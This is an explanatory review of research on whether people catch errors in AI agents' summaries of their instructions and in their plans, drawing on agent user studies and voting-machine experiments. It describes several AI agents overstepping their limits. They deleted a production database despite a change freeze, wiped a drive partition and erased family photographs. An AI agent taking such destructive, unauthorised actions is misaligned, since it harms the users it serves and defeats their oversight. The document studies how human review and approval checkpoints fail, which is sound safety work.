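# Testing whether people notice errors in an AI system's summary of their instructions

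## What an intent summary is and what approving it is meant to prevent

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for a user by taking actions itself, such as editing files, sending messages, canceling subscriptions, or spending money. Before starting, many agents now show the user a short statement of their interpretation of the task and wait for the user to approve it or send it back. An *intent summary* is any such statement, including a proposed plan that serves the same purpose.

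Approval comes before the action because some actions happen too quickly for anyone to stop them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 publicly reported incidents. In one, a coding agent deleted a production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. Someone reading a plan beforehand could have prevented this, provided the plan mentioned the deletion and the reader noticed it.

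Suppose an office manager tells an agent, "Cancel licences unused for 90 days, except the design team's, and ask me before spending over $500." The agent replies that it will cancel all software licences unused for 90 days and ask before spending more than $500. Both numbers are right and the sentence reads well, but the exception for the design team is missing. If the manager approves the summary, the designers lose software she meant them to keep. The omission is a consequential error, which is a difference between the summary and what the user wanted that would cause harm or unwanted action if approved. Replacing "licences" with "subscriptions" would be a harmless difference.

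### Where intent summaries appear today

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a plan mode in which the agent reads the code, runs commands to explore it and writes a plan. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the program blocks edits to the source until the user approves the plan, except in sessions started with permission to bypass such checks. The user can ask for changes or edit the plan in a text editor. When approving the plan, the user chooses whether to review each later edit or switch to auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions instead. In auto mode, the plan may be the last thing a person checks before the code changes. Sessions start in auto mode by default on several Anthropic subscriptions, so users on those subscriptions who want to approve a plan generally have to turn on plan mode.

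Some AI research assistants restate the user's question as a plan. Google's Deep Research agent searches the web and writes a long report. If developers turn on collaborative planning, the agent first proposes a research plan, which the user can review, modify or approve over several turns, according to Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent*. The consumer app has "Edit plan" and "Start research" buttons. A report usually takes five to ten minutes, according to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*. Misreading the question does little harm here if the user sees that the report is off the point, but more if the report answers a slightly different question and the user doesn't notice.

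The most literal playback is in the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases that AI agents make on a user's behalf. Some of these purchases happen while the user is away, such as buying two concert tickets for no more than $1,000 the moment they go on sale. For such purchases, the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the agent to "repeat back to the User what they think they are expected to purchase". The user confirms with a fingerprint or similar check, which produces a signed mandate listing the conditions under which the agent may buy.

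AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* allows only deterministic software, never a language model, to display the mandate and collect the user's consent. It also requires the merchant to check the final purchase against every condition that applies to it. There is no such protection for the step before the user signs, when the shopping agent works out what the user wants and composes the mandate. How the agent works this out is outside the specification's scope. The parties can use signed mandates in a dispute as evidence of what the user saw, so an error that the user overlooks becomes a signed record of the user's consent to it. The specification does not settle who then bears the loss.

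People do seem to want an AI system to pause before acting. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals, all early adopters of AI, to write instructions for a long project twice, once for an AI system and once for a human colleague. Participants consistently wanted the system to reflect on the request and clarify what they meant first. They did not run the instructions, so the study doesn't show how carefully they would read the system's summary.

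### Four things that can differ

Four things may not match in the case of the cancelled licences: what the manager wants, what she wrote, the wording of the summary, and what the agent then does.

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical definition of what a user wants when a language model writes a program for someone who cannot read it. It treats the user's intent as a set *U* of acceptable programs, since there are usually many ways to do the same job. A program *p* is correct if and only if it belongs to *U*. No software can test this directly, because only the user knows *U*. The researchers therefore use a formal specification *s* that is close enough to ordinary language for the user to confirm, and have a verifier check that *p* satisfies *s*. If the user described the task well, the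 researchers expect *P(s)*, the set of all programs that satisfy *s*, to contain all of *U* and probably other programs too, because people leave details out.

The licence summary breaks that expectation. If we replace "programs" with "courses of action", *P(s)* contains only courses that cancel every idle licence, while *U* contains only courses that leave the design team's licences alone. If the designers have even one idle licence, no course is in both sets, so an agent that faithfully follows the approved summary will do the wrong thing. A vague summary, such as "tidy up the unused licences", is less dangerous in this one respect because it still allows the right course.

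Approval relies on the manager comparing the summary with what she wants, which only she can do. This comparison can expose an agent's misreading, such as the lost exception, or a mistake in her own message. If she meant to spare the finance team as well but forgot to write it down, a summary that repeated her message perfectly would be wrong. She might realise this when she read it, but a colleague who checked the summary against her message would find no error.

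Ambiguous words are harder to deal with. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One reading keeps a single copy of each number and gives 1, 2, 3, 4. Another deletes every number that occurs more than once and gives 1, 3, 4. The summary "remove the duplicates" would fit both, so the user would approve it whichever they had in mind. "Unused" in the licence request is also ambiguous, because it is unclear whether a licence counts as used if the program merely opens when the computer starts. The user can catch a wrong reading only where the summary is more specific than the request. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asked Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent, to clean up a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. A list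 of folders might have saved the photographs, but reading "I will clean up your desktop" carefully would not have.

A reviewer cannot prevent some failures, because the summary is correct and the agent then carries it out wrongly. In the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a founder's production database despite an explicit freeze on changes. Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache. OpenAI's Operator bought a dozen eggs for about $31 after a journalist asked it to find cheap ones. A reviewer would have been right to approve an accurate summary of any of these requests, and the damage could still have followed. The researchers conclude that approval checkpoints would miss some of the failures in their collection. In the licence case, the same kind of failure would occur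 if the summary included the design team's exception, the manager rightly approved it, and the agent cancelled the designers' licences anyway. Preventing that requires controls on the action itself, like those AP2 imposes on merchants.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

When a summary contains an error the reviewer is able to catch, she should reject it, and she should approve a summary that is correct. Her review has four possible outcomes, since the summary can be right or wrong and she can approve or reject it.

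| | Reviewer rejects the summary | Reviewer approves the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Summary has an error (design team's exception missing) | Hit: the manager points out the missing exception before the agent acts | Miss: the agent cancels the designers' licences |
| Summary is correct (exception included) | False alarm: the manager sends back a sound summary and loses time | Correct approval: the agent has the right instructions |

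A rejection counts as a hit only if the manager identifies the error. If she rejects the faulty summary because she misremembers her spending limit as $300, the designers keep their licences for now, but she may well approve the next version with the exception still missing.

The detection rate, or hit rate, is the share of erroneous summaries whose error the reviewer identifies. Prevalence is the share of all summaries that contain an error. In an invented example, the manager reviews 200 summaries in a year and 10 of them have a consequential error, a prevalence of 5 per cent. She identifies the error in 7 and approves the other 3, so her detection rate is 70 per cent. She also rejects 19 of the 190 correct summaries, a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. She therefore makes the right decision on 178 of the 200 summaries, or 89 per cent. A manager who approved all 200 without reading them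 would have been right 95 per cent of the time with a detection rate of zero, so overall accuracy is nearly useless as a measure of the check when errors are rare.

In ordinary use, nobody has a list of which summaries were wrong. People discover a missed error when they notice the harm it caused, if they ever do. Researchers therefore put known mistakes, called seeded errors, into summaries to see whether the reviewer catches them. To make a test item from the licence case, they would delete the words about the design team from a correct summary and record whether the participant objects to the omission.

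A comprehension test, by contrast, uses questions to check whether a reader has understood a text. The manager might be asked which licences the agent will cancel and when it will consult her. She could correctly answer "all those unused for 90 days" and "above $500", get full marks, and still approve a summary that will lead the agent to take away the designers' software. She understood the text but didn't compare it with her own request. That comparison is easy to skip when people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for themselves.

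### Why alignment researchers depend on the check

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Some of its proposals for much more capable systems make the approval step central. Herd (2024), in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system that pursues goals, reflects on itself and keeps learning under its own direction. Herd expects developers to design the first such systems to follow instructions, because nobody knows how to specify human values precisely enough to build them in. One name for this aim is "do what I mean and check".

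An AI system could check its instructions the way a good employee does. When first asked to prepare a set of reports, the employee repeats back which reports they will prepare, where the information will come from and when they will finish. If told to set up a European division, they bring the possible plans to the boss before committing to any, because each plan opens and closes different options for the company. An AI system built on this pattern would learn what people tend to mean by their words, keep track of its own uncertainty, and ask before doing anything elaborate. Herd hopes that even if the system's aims were only roughly right at first, people would stay involved and correct them as it grew more capable.

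Herd estimates that current language models understand what people mean more than 90 per cent of the time. This is a rough judgement rather than a measurement, but if it is right, as many as one request in ten could be misunderstood, and the check is meant to catch those. A year later, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd (2025) was less optimistic about how easy the approach would be, but more convinced that developers would try it. Herd argues there that having the system predict the outcomes of major requests before it acts would help in proportion to how well it predicts, but would not be foolproof.

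That caution concerns the machine's part in the check, but the human's part can also fail. Having the employee repeat the instructions protects the boss only if the boss notices that a report is missing from the list. Herd also expects human oversight to become more high-level as the systems become more intelligent. Each approval would then cover more action and show less detail, making a dropped exception harder to see.

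The same dependence arises in software research. Lahiri, of Microsoft Research, calls for work on *intent formalization*, the automatic translation of a user's informal intent into formal specifications. These range from a few example inputs and outputs to complete logical descriptions of what a program must do. Other tools can then test the program against the specification or prove that the program satisfies it. Councilman and colleagues built such a checker for Ansible, a language for configuring computers. On 21 programming tasks, it verified correct programs in 83 per cent of cases and identified incorrect ones in 92 per cent.

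Tools of this kind help make the resulting action match the approved summary, which the reviewer cannot see for themselves. They do not help make the summary match what the user wants because, as Lahiri points out, only the user can say whether a specification is correct. Formal notation does not make omissions easy to spot, either. Expert reviewers labelled as "strong" one specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists, but not every shared element to occur in the result, so a program that always returned an empty list would have passed. Automated tests later exposed the fault.

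One remedy is to ask users about specific cases instead of having them read specifications. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which they give different outputs, and asks the user about those cases. For example, it might ask whether the shared elements of 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should be 2, 2. A user who answers no rules out every candidate that keeps duplicates. In a small study with 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with this help as without it. The licence agent could similarly pick one designer's idle licence and ask the manager whether to cancel it.

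## How often AI users have caught errors in studies

In five studies, researchers asked people to check what an AI system proposed or produced, and participants caught between roughly one error in eight and two in three. The researchers never planted errors in summaries of instructions that participants had written themselves, so the figures are indirect evidence about someone in the office manager's position. The range is wide partly because the researchers counted different things as catching an error.

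### Requirements broken in plain sight

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the most tightly controlled of the experiments, gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, from a set of six that included renting an apartment in Chicago, fitting a smart lock and planning a night in New York. Participants read a brief, pressed a button to send a prewritten request, and received about 200 words of advice, with one paragraph on each of three firm requirements. For the New York trip, the hotel had to cost under $360 including mandatory fees, lunch had to be available around 12:30 on Saturday, and no afternoon activity could require booking and paying in advance. Each participant saw one reply that met all three requirements and two that each broke one.

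Spotting the seeded errors took attention but no expertise. One reply recommended a hotel with a base rate of $339 and a mandatory fee of $45, for a total of $384. Another told someone who needed a lock within a week to fit it themselves, then mentioned that the mounting bracket takes two weeks to arrive. The replies described the hotels and locks accurately, so participants could find each error by comparing the reply with the requirements shown beside it on the screen.

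The researchers told participants to evaluate each reply against the stated requirements and to consider their own preferences. They promised a £0.20 bonus for careful answers and did not mention errors beforehand. Participants then either accepted the reply or chose paragraphs to change and wrote what they would ask the assistant. At the end, the researchers explained both errors and asked participants whether they had noticed them.

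The assistant gave half the participants advice immediately, without asking them any questions. These participants named the broken requirement in writing on 38 per cent of the faulty replies and accepted 39 per cent unchanged. On most of the rest, they asked for some change but didn't mention the error. The detection rate is therefore 38 per cent, because someone who asks for a quieter hotel when the error is that the hotel costs too much hasn't caught the error.

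When the researchers later revealed the errors, the same participants claimed to have noticed 50 per cent of them. Hindsight may have inflated that number, but some people seem to have noticed an error and accepted it anyway. Across the experiment, participants kept the faulty paragraph in 24 per cent of the cases where they said they had noticed the problem. They kept it in 90 per cent of the cases where they said they had only suspected something, almost as often as when they had noticed nothing.

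Participants claimed a nonexistent violation on only about 1 per cent of trials. But those who got their advice immediately sent back 39 per cent of the correct replies, usually because they wanted a different option or more information. How often people send a reply back is therefore a poor measure of how often they catch errors.

An earlier pilot suggests that people would have caught other kinds of error less often. Zheng and colleagues showed 21 people one reply that broke a requirement and another that contradicted its own source. Six people identified the broken requirement and only one identified the factual error, so the researchers dropped factual errors from the main experiment. Broken requirements are more relevant to intent summaries, since leaving out an exception for the design team is an error of that kind.

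In a smaller study, people missed similar problems while an agent was working for them. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lets the user edit its plan before it starts. One assigned task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent could not find the child's price and made an estimate. Three participants noticed this, but none of them went on to get the right answer.

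The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent brought it up and the other because they happened to be watching the screen at the right moment. Much as with "unused" in the licence request, the agent decided something the user had left open. Nobody planted these errors, and 12 participants are too few to give a reliable rate.

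### Faulty plans and faulty rules

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the study closest in form to approving an intent summary, because participants saw each plan before it was carried out. The 248 online participants each worked through six assigned errands, such as exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, wrote a step-by-step plan for each errand. Three of the plans were correct, and three contained errors that the model had made itself. About half the participants could edit the plans, and the rest could only read them. All of them answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome.

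Among participants who could only read the plan, between 3 and 21 per cent distrusted a faulty one, depending on the errand and on whether they would also supervise the agent's actions later. Between 3 and 19 per cent of the same participants distrusted a correct plan. Averaged over the errands and groups, distrust was about 13 per cent for both faulty and correct plans, so the few people who withheld their trust were no better than chance at picking out the faulty ones. Across all participants, He and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.06 between trust in a plan and its quality.

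The comparison has a weakness, because a plan that experts marked down could still work. The credit card plan had a fault, but the agent still reached the right result 78 per cent of the time without user involvement, so trusting the plan was often reasonable. The currency errand is a clearer test. It required two transactions, which the plan put into a single step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it never made one of the transactions, and every run with the original plan failed. Participants had learned the one-action rule in a tutorial, yet only 11 per cent of one read-only group and 20 per cent of the other distrusted the plan. Among participants who could edit the plan and had a button for splitting a step in two, 10 to 13 per cent ended up with a correct result.

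This fault was arguably harder to see than a missing exception, because the plan mentioned both transactions and a reader had to know how the agent would interpret the layout. But participants had a small financial reason to look, as they earned £0.05 for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

Letting people edit the plans also did some harm. The alarm-setting task started with a correct plan, and the agent completed it in 95 and 89 per cent of cases when participants left the plan alone. Where they could edit it, success fell to 75 and 82 per cent. A reviewer who cannot tell good plans from bad ones may make a good plan worse, and a detection rate does not measure that harm.

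People might do better if told plainly that the statement in front of them could be wrong. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, did almost exactly that when they asked 62 people whether a set of rules guaranteed that a team of robots would win a game of capture the flag on a grid. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true and when. A rule set was valid only if every course of action it allowed led to a win. In the notation used earlier for the licence summary, participants judged whether *P(s)*, everything the rules permit, lies wholly inside *U*, everything that achieves the goal.

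Participants practised with feedback, then judged 30 cases each. They could answer that the rules guaranteed a win, that no plan could satisfy the rules, or that the rules left room for a loss. The researchers paid them $0.67 for each right answer and offered a further $25 for the best score. Participants were right 45 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing.

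Participants were right more often than wrong when the rules were valid, but the reverse was true when the rules allowed a loss. The researchers call this an affirmation bias. For a safeguard, it is worse than the opposite bias because it lets dangerous rule sets through. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

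In some cases, participants read the rules in indented English instead of as a formula. They preferred the English, but the researchers found no evidence that it made their judgements more accurate. Plain wording therefore doesn't guarantee that readers will work out what a statement permits. Proponents of formal specifications had rarely checked whether readers could do this. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers claiming that people could interpret such specifications, and none had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

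Reviewing an intent summary is usually easier than what Siu's participants did, because the manager has to notice that a phrase is missing, whereas they had to imagine every way a game could go. The 45 per cent also includes correct judgements of valid rules, so it is not a detection rate and is not comparable to the 38 per cent in Zheng's experiment.

### Faster reviews that find no more errors

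Many AI systems ask questions before they act to try to prevent misunderstandings. The other half of the participants in Zheng's experiment had an assistant that did this. Before replying, it asked two questions about preferences, each with two possible answers. With the smart lock, it might ask whether participants would rather install the lock themselves or have someone else do it. Both the correct and the faulty replies followed the participant's answers. The errors always concerned a firm requirement from the brief.

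These participants read each reply for an average of 55 seconds before opening the evaluation page, compared with 81 seconds for participants whose assistant asked nothing. They then completed the evaluation in 60 seconds instead of 81. They also spent less time than the other group reading correct replies, so the difference in reading time is not simply due to people dealing with errors they had found.

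They also let more errors through. The table shows what happened to the faulty replies. Its last two columns divide the replies that followed questions by whether the error was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about or in the part it had not.

| Faulty replies | No questions | Questions first | Error near a question | Error away from the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant accepted the reply unchanged | 39% | 52% | 60% | 43% |
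| Participant named the error in writing | 38% | 30% | 23% | 37% |
| Participant later reported noticing it | 50% | 40% | 37% | 43% |

The rise in acceptance from 39 to 52 per cent is statistically significant. The falls in naming and noticing between the two halves of the experiment are not, so they could be due to chance. Comparing errors within the group that answered questions gives stronger evidence on acceptance and naming, because the same people saw both kinds of error. They named 23 per cent of errors in parts of the decision they had discussed with the assistant and 37 per cent of errors elsewhere. The difference in how often they later reported noticing the error could also be due to chance.

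For example, a participant says she would rather fit the lock herself. The reply recommends that she do so, but adds that the bracket will arrive in two weeks, which is after her deadline. The error therefore appears next to a preference that was recorded correctly. Many agents ask a few questions and then restate the task, so their summaries of what the user wants may often contain errors placed like this one. The experiment cannot separate the effect of answering a question from the effect of reading advice that suits the participant's taste, because the two always occurred together.

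The questions made people more satisfied. On seven-point scales, participants who had answered them rated the assistant higher for understanding what mattered to them (5.4 against 4.9) and felt less need to double-check its plans (5.1 against 5.7). Their general trust in the assistant did not differ significantly. A company that measured only satisfaction would have judged the questions a success.

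Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tried to make an agent's work easier to check. In their second study, they asked 12 people to judge answers that Magentic-UI had already produced, imagining that they had set the tasks themselves. The researchers tried three ways of presenting the agent's work: a flowchart of its actions, a short text with links to supporting screenshots, and a "specification" that listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. For example, a specification might record that the agent had assumed a family would bring no guests when it priced a museum membership.

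Of the three displays, the specification is the most like an intent summary, although people saw it after the work instead of before. Participants recognised 65 per cent of the wrong answers with it, 52 per cent with the linked text and 39 per cent with the flowchart. They also liked it best. However, each display came with its own questions, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so the specification may have had easier errors. Participants spent about nine minutes on each wrong answer with the specification, seven with the flowchart and five with the linked text. For some questions, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct response.

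The third study was a fairer test. The researchers built the requirements and assumptions into a new interface that linked each item to the part of the agent's record that supported it. Twelve new participants used both this interface and a plain record of the agent's steps, on sets of four answers, two of them wrong. Overall accuracy was 73 per cent with the plain record and 77 per cent with the new interface, a difference the researchers do not consider meaningful.

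The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the plain record and the same number with the new interface. Accuracy rose slightly with the new interface only because participants did better on correct answers, two of which they had wrongly rejected with the plain record. Participants who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface, compared with 271 with the plain record. Those who approved a wrong answer were more confident, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. Both estimates are imprecise because there were so few participants, and the data are compatible with no time saved.

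The checklist may have limited what anyone could catch, because the researchers filled it in by hand from the agent's account of what it had done. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick beside it. An intent summary has the same weakness when the system that misread the request also writes the summary.

### One dangerous command among many

The largest of the five studies found one of the lowest rates of catching errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research vendor hired to code in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour was of interest. As they worked, Claude Code repeatedly asked for permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced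 the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the request.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the dangerous command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic presents this as human review getting worse as sessions lengthen, which is plausible, but it doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been hastier from the start.

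The company had a stake in the result, because it published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default. The AI model that reviews actions in that mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer with a production database. The company also does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so readers cannot tell how selective their refusals were. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

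The testers were also doing a different job from someone reviewing an intent summary, because a permission request shows a single technical step and does not restate what the user wants. To refuse the planted command, a tester had to recognise that it was dangerous, which anyone with enough knowledge could do without knowing the project's purpose. The manager's summary, which says the agent will cancel all licences unused for 90 days, contains nothing alarming and is wrong only because of something she asked for. She also sees one summary before a task instead of dozens of requests during it, so the decline over long sessions may not apply to her unless she delegates many tasks a day.

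Anthropic reports that in ordinary use of Claude Code, users approve 97 per cent of permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents. The company takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more, and it may well be right, since people who approved plans by reflex would not reject so many.

Neither figure is a detection rate, because nobody established how many of the commands or plans were wrong. Most permission requests probably deserved approval. Users may reject a plan because they have thought of a better approach or want more detail, much as Zheng's participants sent back 39 per cent of correct replies when the assistant had asked them no questions. If ten of every hundred plans contained a consequential error, users could reject 39 of the hundred and still approve most of the ten with errors.

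### Nobody checked a summary of their own request

The table compares the five studies. For Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, it shows the third study, the only one that compared two displays under equal conditions.

| Study | What people checked | Where the errors came from | What the researchers asked or told them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, 180 people | Advice in reply to a prewritten request | Seeded | To evaluate it against the requirements, with no mention of errors | Named 38% of errors, or 30% after answering questions |
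| He and colleagues, 248 people | Plans for assigned errands, before the agent acted | The model's own mistakes | To say whether they trusted the plan | 3–21% distrusted a faulty plan they could not edit |
| Siu and colleagues, 62 people | Formal rules for a robot game | Rule sets that the researchers knew to be invalid | To decide whether the rules guaranteed a win | 45% of all judgements right, including those on valid rules |
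| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people | Answers from finished tasks | The agent's own mistakes | To say whether the answer was correct | Caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface |
| Anthropic, 1,053 people | Permission requests during coding | Seeded | Nothing about the behaviour under study | 13.6% refused the dangerous command |

None of these studies planted errors in summaries of participants' own free-form instructions. The study by He and colleagues is closest in format, because participants read a plan before the agent carried it out. The study by Zheng and colleagues is closest in the mental work required, because participants had to compare a text with a set of requirements and notice the mismatch. But the researchers supplied the task in both studies. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each participant ran one task of their own choosing, but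 the error counts cover only the three assigned tasks.

It is hard to say which way this gap distorts the figures. The manager should be more careful than the participants were, because she knows her designers and will hear from them if their software disappears, whereas someone planning an imaginary night in New York loses nothing if the hotel is over budget. But the participants had the requirements in a bulleted list beside the reply. The manager's are in a message she may have written quickly between meetings, and she never wrote some of them down. Because she wrote the request, she may also read the summary expecting to find the exception there.

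Researchers probably assign tasks so often because, having written the requirements, they know which replies break them. If participants bring their own requests, only they can say what a correct summary would contain, and the researcher has to find that out before planting an error.

Participants in Zheng's experiment expressed their own wishes only in their answers to the clarifying questions, and the faulty replies always respected those answers. The experiment therefore did not test whether people notice when a reply contradicts something they said, such as when a participant chooses to fit the lock herself and the reply arranges for a locksmith. The researchers acknowledge that their findings may not hold for errors of that kind.

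## What voting research shows about checking a machine's record of one's own choices

Voting researchers have been running experiments close to the missing one on AI summaries since at least 2007. A voter chooses candidates on a touch screen, the machine shows the choices again on a final screen or a sheet of paper, and the voter accepts this record or objects. The researchers secretly alter the record and count how many people notice. As with an intent summary, only the person who made the choices can say whether the record is right. Detection rates range from under 7 per cent to almost 99 per cent, depending mainly on what voters were told to do and what they could compare the record with.

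### Altered review screens

In the early 2000s, many American counties bought voting machines that stored votes electronically and displayed them on a review screen before the voter cast the ballot. *The Usability of Electronic Voting Machines and How Votes Can Be Changed Without Detection* (Everett, 2007) reports two experiments that altered this screen. In one, the machine added or removed two or eight whole contests. In the other, it switched one, two or eight votes to a different candidate or to "None". A questionnaire afterwards told participants about the changes and asked whether they had noticed them.

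Seventeen of the 53 people whose screens had gained or lost contests (32 per cent) said they had noticed, as did 37 of the 100 people whose votes had been switched. Hindsight may have inflated these figures, as in Zheng's experiment. Everett asked only people who had seen an altered screen, so there is no false-alarm rate for comparison.

Switching more votes did not significantly improve detection. People noticed 29 per cent of the time when one vote had changed and 44 per cent when eight had. Voting from a slate, a sheet of paper telling participants whom to choose in every contest, made a much bigger difference. With a slate, 52 per cent noticed in the first experiment and 60 per cent in the second, compared with 12 and 18 per cent of those who chose for themselves. The participants who chose for themselves are more like the office manager, though the candidates were invented and they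 had little reason to remember the names. Everett warns that participants in official tests of voting machines are usually told how to vote, so the tests will overestimate how many real voters notice a problem.

In the vote-switching experiment, 95 per cent of participants said they had checked their ballot somewhat or very carefully, but most of them had missed the change. Participants' claims to have checked are therefore poor evidence that they did.

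Campbell and Byrne (2009), in *Now Do Voters Notice Review Screen Anomalies?*, followed up by testing explicit warnings and a redesigned review screen. Half the participants noticed the alterations, according to Byrne's slides on the study, compared with Everett's 32 and 37 per cent. The other half would still have cast an altered ballot.

### A mock election in two libraries

Later studies looked at paper ballots instead of screens. A ballot marking device is a computer that takes the voter's choices on a screen and prints them on a paper ballot, which the voter then carries to a scanner. The paper is the official record, so if the device misprints a vote, a recount will repeat the error unless the voter catches it before scanning the ballot.

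Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues (2020), in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, tested whether people notice errors on their printed ballots. They bought used voting machines, modified them to print ballots, and invited 241 people at two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, to try "a new type of voting machine". The ballot had 13 contests from the city's 2018 election, with the real candidates. The review screen was accurate, but every printout had an error in one contest. An observer noted whether each participant looked at the paper for at least two seconds, and the researchers recorded who told a poll worker about the error.

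Of the 91 participants who received no prompting, 40 per cent looked at the printout and six people (6.6 per cent) reported the error. When an exit survey asked whether they had noticed anything odd, 7.8 per cent correctly identified the altered contest, which means that few people had noticed the error without reporting it. The other 150 participants received a sign, a spoken reminder, or a reminder and a slate.

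| What participants received | People | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompting | 91 | 40% | 7% |
| A sign above the scanner telling them to check | 30 | 13% | 7% |
| A reminder at check-in, before voting | 30 | 47% | 7% |
| A statement at the scanner that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| A question at the scanner: had they carefully reviewed each selection? | 31 | 39% | 13% |
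| A slate, plus the statement | 13 | 100% | 38% |
| A slate, plus the question | 21 | 95% | 86% |

The sign and the early reminder had no measurable effect on reporting. Eleven of the 30 people in the sign group never noticed the sign. Spoken reminders worked better when they came after the ballot was printed and before it went into the scanner.

The statement about the official record got nearly everyone to look at the printout, but it did not make those who looked more likely to report the error. Assuming everyone who reported the error had looked at the printout, 6 of the 36 people who looked without a prompt reported it (17 per cent), compared with 4 of the 23 who looked after the statement (also 17 per cent). Two seconds was enough to count as looking, so many of them may only have glanced at it.

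A slate combined with a pointed question produced by far the best result, but that group had only 21 people. It was the only one of the two groups with a slate to report significantly more errors. The choices on the slate were random rather than the participants' own, and people following unfamiliar instructions may check more carefully than people voting as they please. Eight of the 34 people with a slate did not follow it, and only one of those eight noticed the error. Bernhard and colleagues recommend that voters bring their own lists to the polls, but they did not test that.

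Some participants did not think the paper needed checking. When asked whether they had reviewed it, one replied, "I checked it on the screen, it better be right." *How voters review and verify ballots*, a separate study by the Center for Civic Design, found that many voters assumed the machine had already recorded their vote.

The one observation of a real polling place suggests that voters there aren't much more careful than participants in a mock election, even though their votes have consequences. Appel, in *Why voters should mark ballots by hand*, reports a study by DeMillo, Kadel and Marks in which half the voters did not inspect their printed ballots. The rest looked for an average of 3.9 seconds at a ballot with 18 contests.

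### Voters who were told to look

A group at Rice University, where Everett had also worked, came to suspect that these low rates combined two different failures. A voter might not look at the ballot, or might look and miss the error. Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, counted the two separately. They gave 108 people a slate, had them vote on a simulated machine, and altered the printed ballots. Only 19 people, or 17.6 per cent, noticed a change. But only 25 had examined the printout at all, and those 19 were among them:

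share who notice = share who look × share of lookers who notice = 25/108 × 19/25 = 19/108

Twenty-three per cent of participants examined the ballot, and 76 per cent of those who did noticed at least one change. Printed and spoken instructions to check raised the share who examined it to 44 per cent, compared with 2 per cent of participants who received no instructions.

The 76 per cent comes mostly from people who chose to look, and they may have been the more careful ones. Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022) made checking compulsory in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* to find out how well people could detect errors when everyone checked. They told 64 participants before voting that their job was to find any differences between the printed ballot and their votes. After printing, they told participants to circle any errors and said there might be none. Participants kept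 their slates throughout. They missed three changes and raised one false alarm across 1,440 contests.

The overall accuracy of 99.8 per cent slightly overstates how well participants detected changes, because most contests were unaltered. If the researchers divided participants evenly between the versions of the experiment, about 224 contests were changed and about 1,216 were not. Participants missed three of the changes, a detection rate of 98.7 per cent, and raised one false alarm. They had no special training and did as well on ballots with 40 contests as on ballots with five. They spent an average of 226 seconds on the long ballots, or nearly six seconds per contest, whereas the voters in the real polling place who looked at their ballots at all spent about a fifth of a second per contest.

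The library study and this one are therefore compatible. Bernhard and colleagues measured how often people detect errors in ordinary use, where they decide for themselves whether to check and how carefully. Kortum and colleagues measured people's ability to detect errors when that decision was made for them. An approval step protects its users only to the extent that they detect errors in ordinary use. A high score from people who were told to look for errors shows that the task is possible, but not that people will do it without being told.

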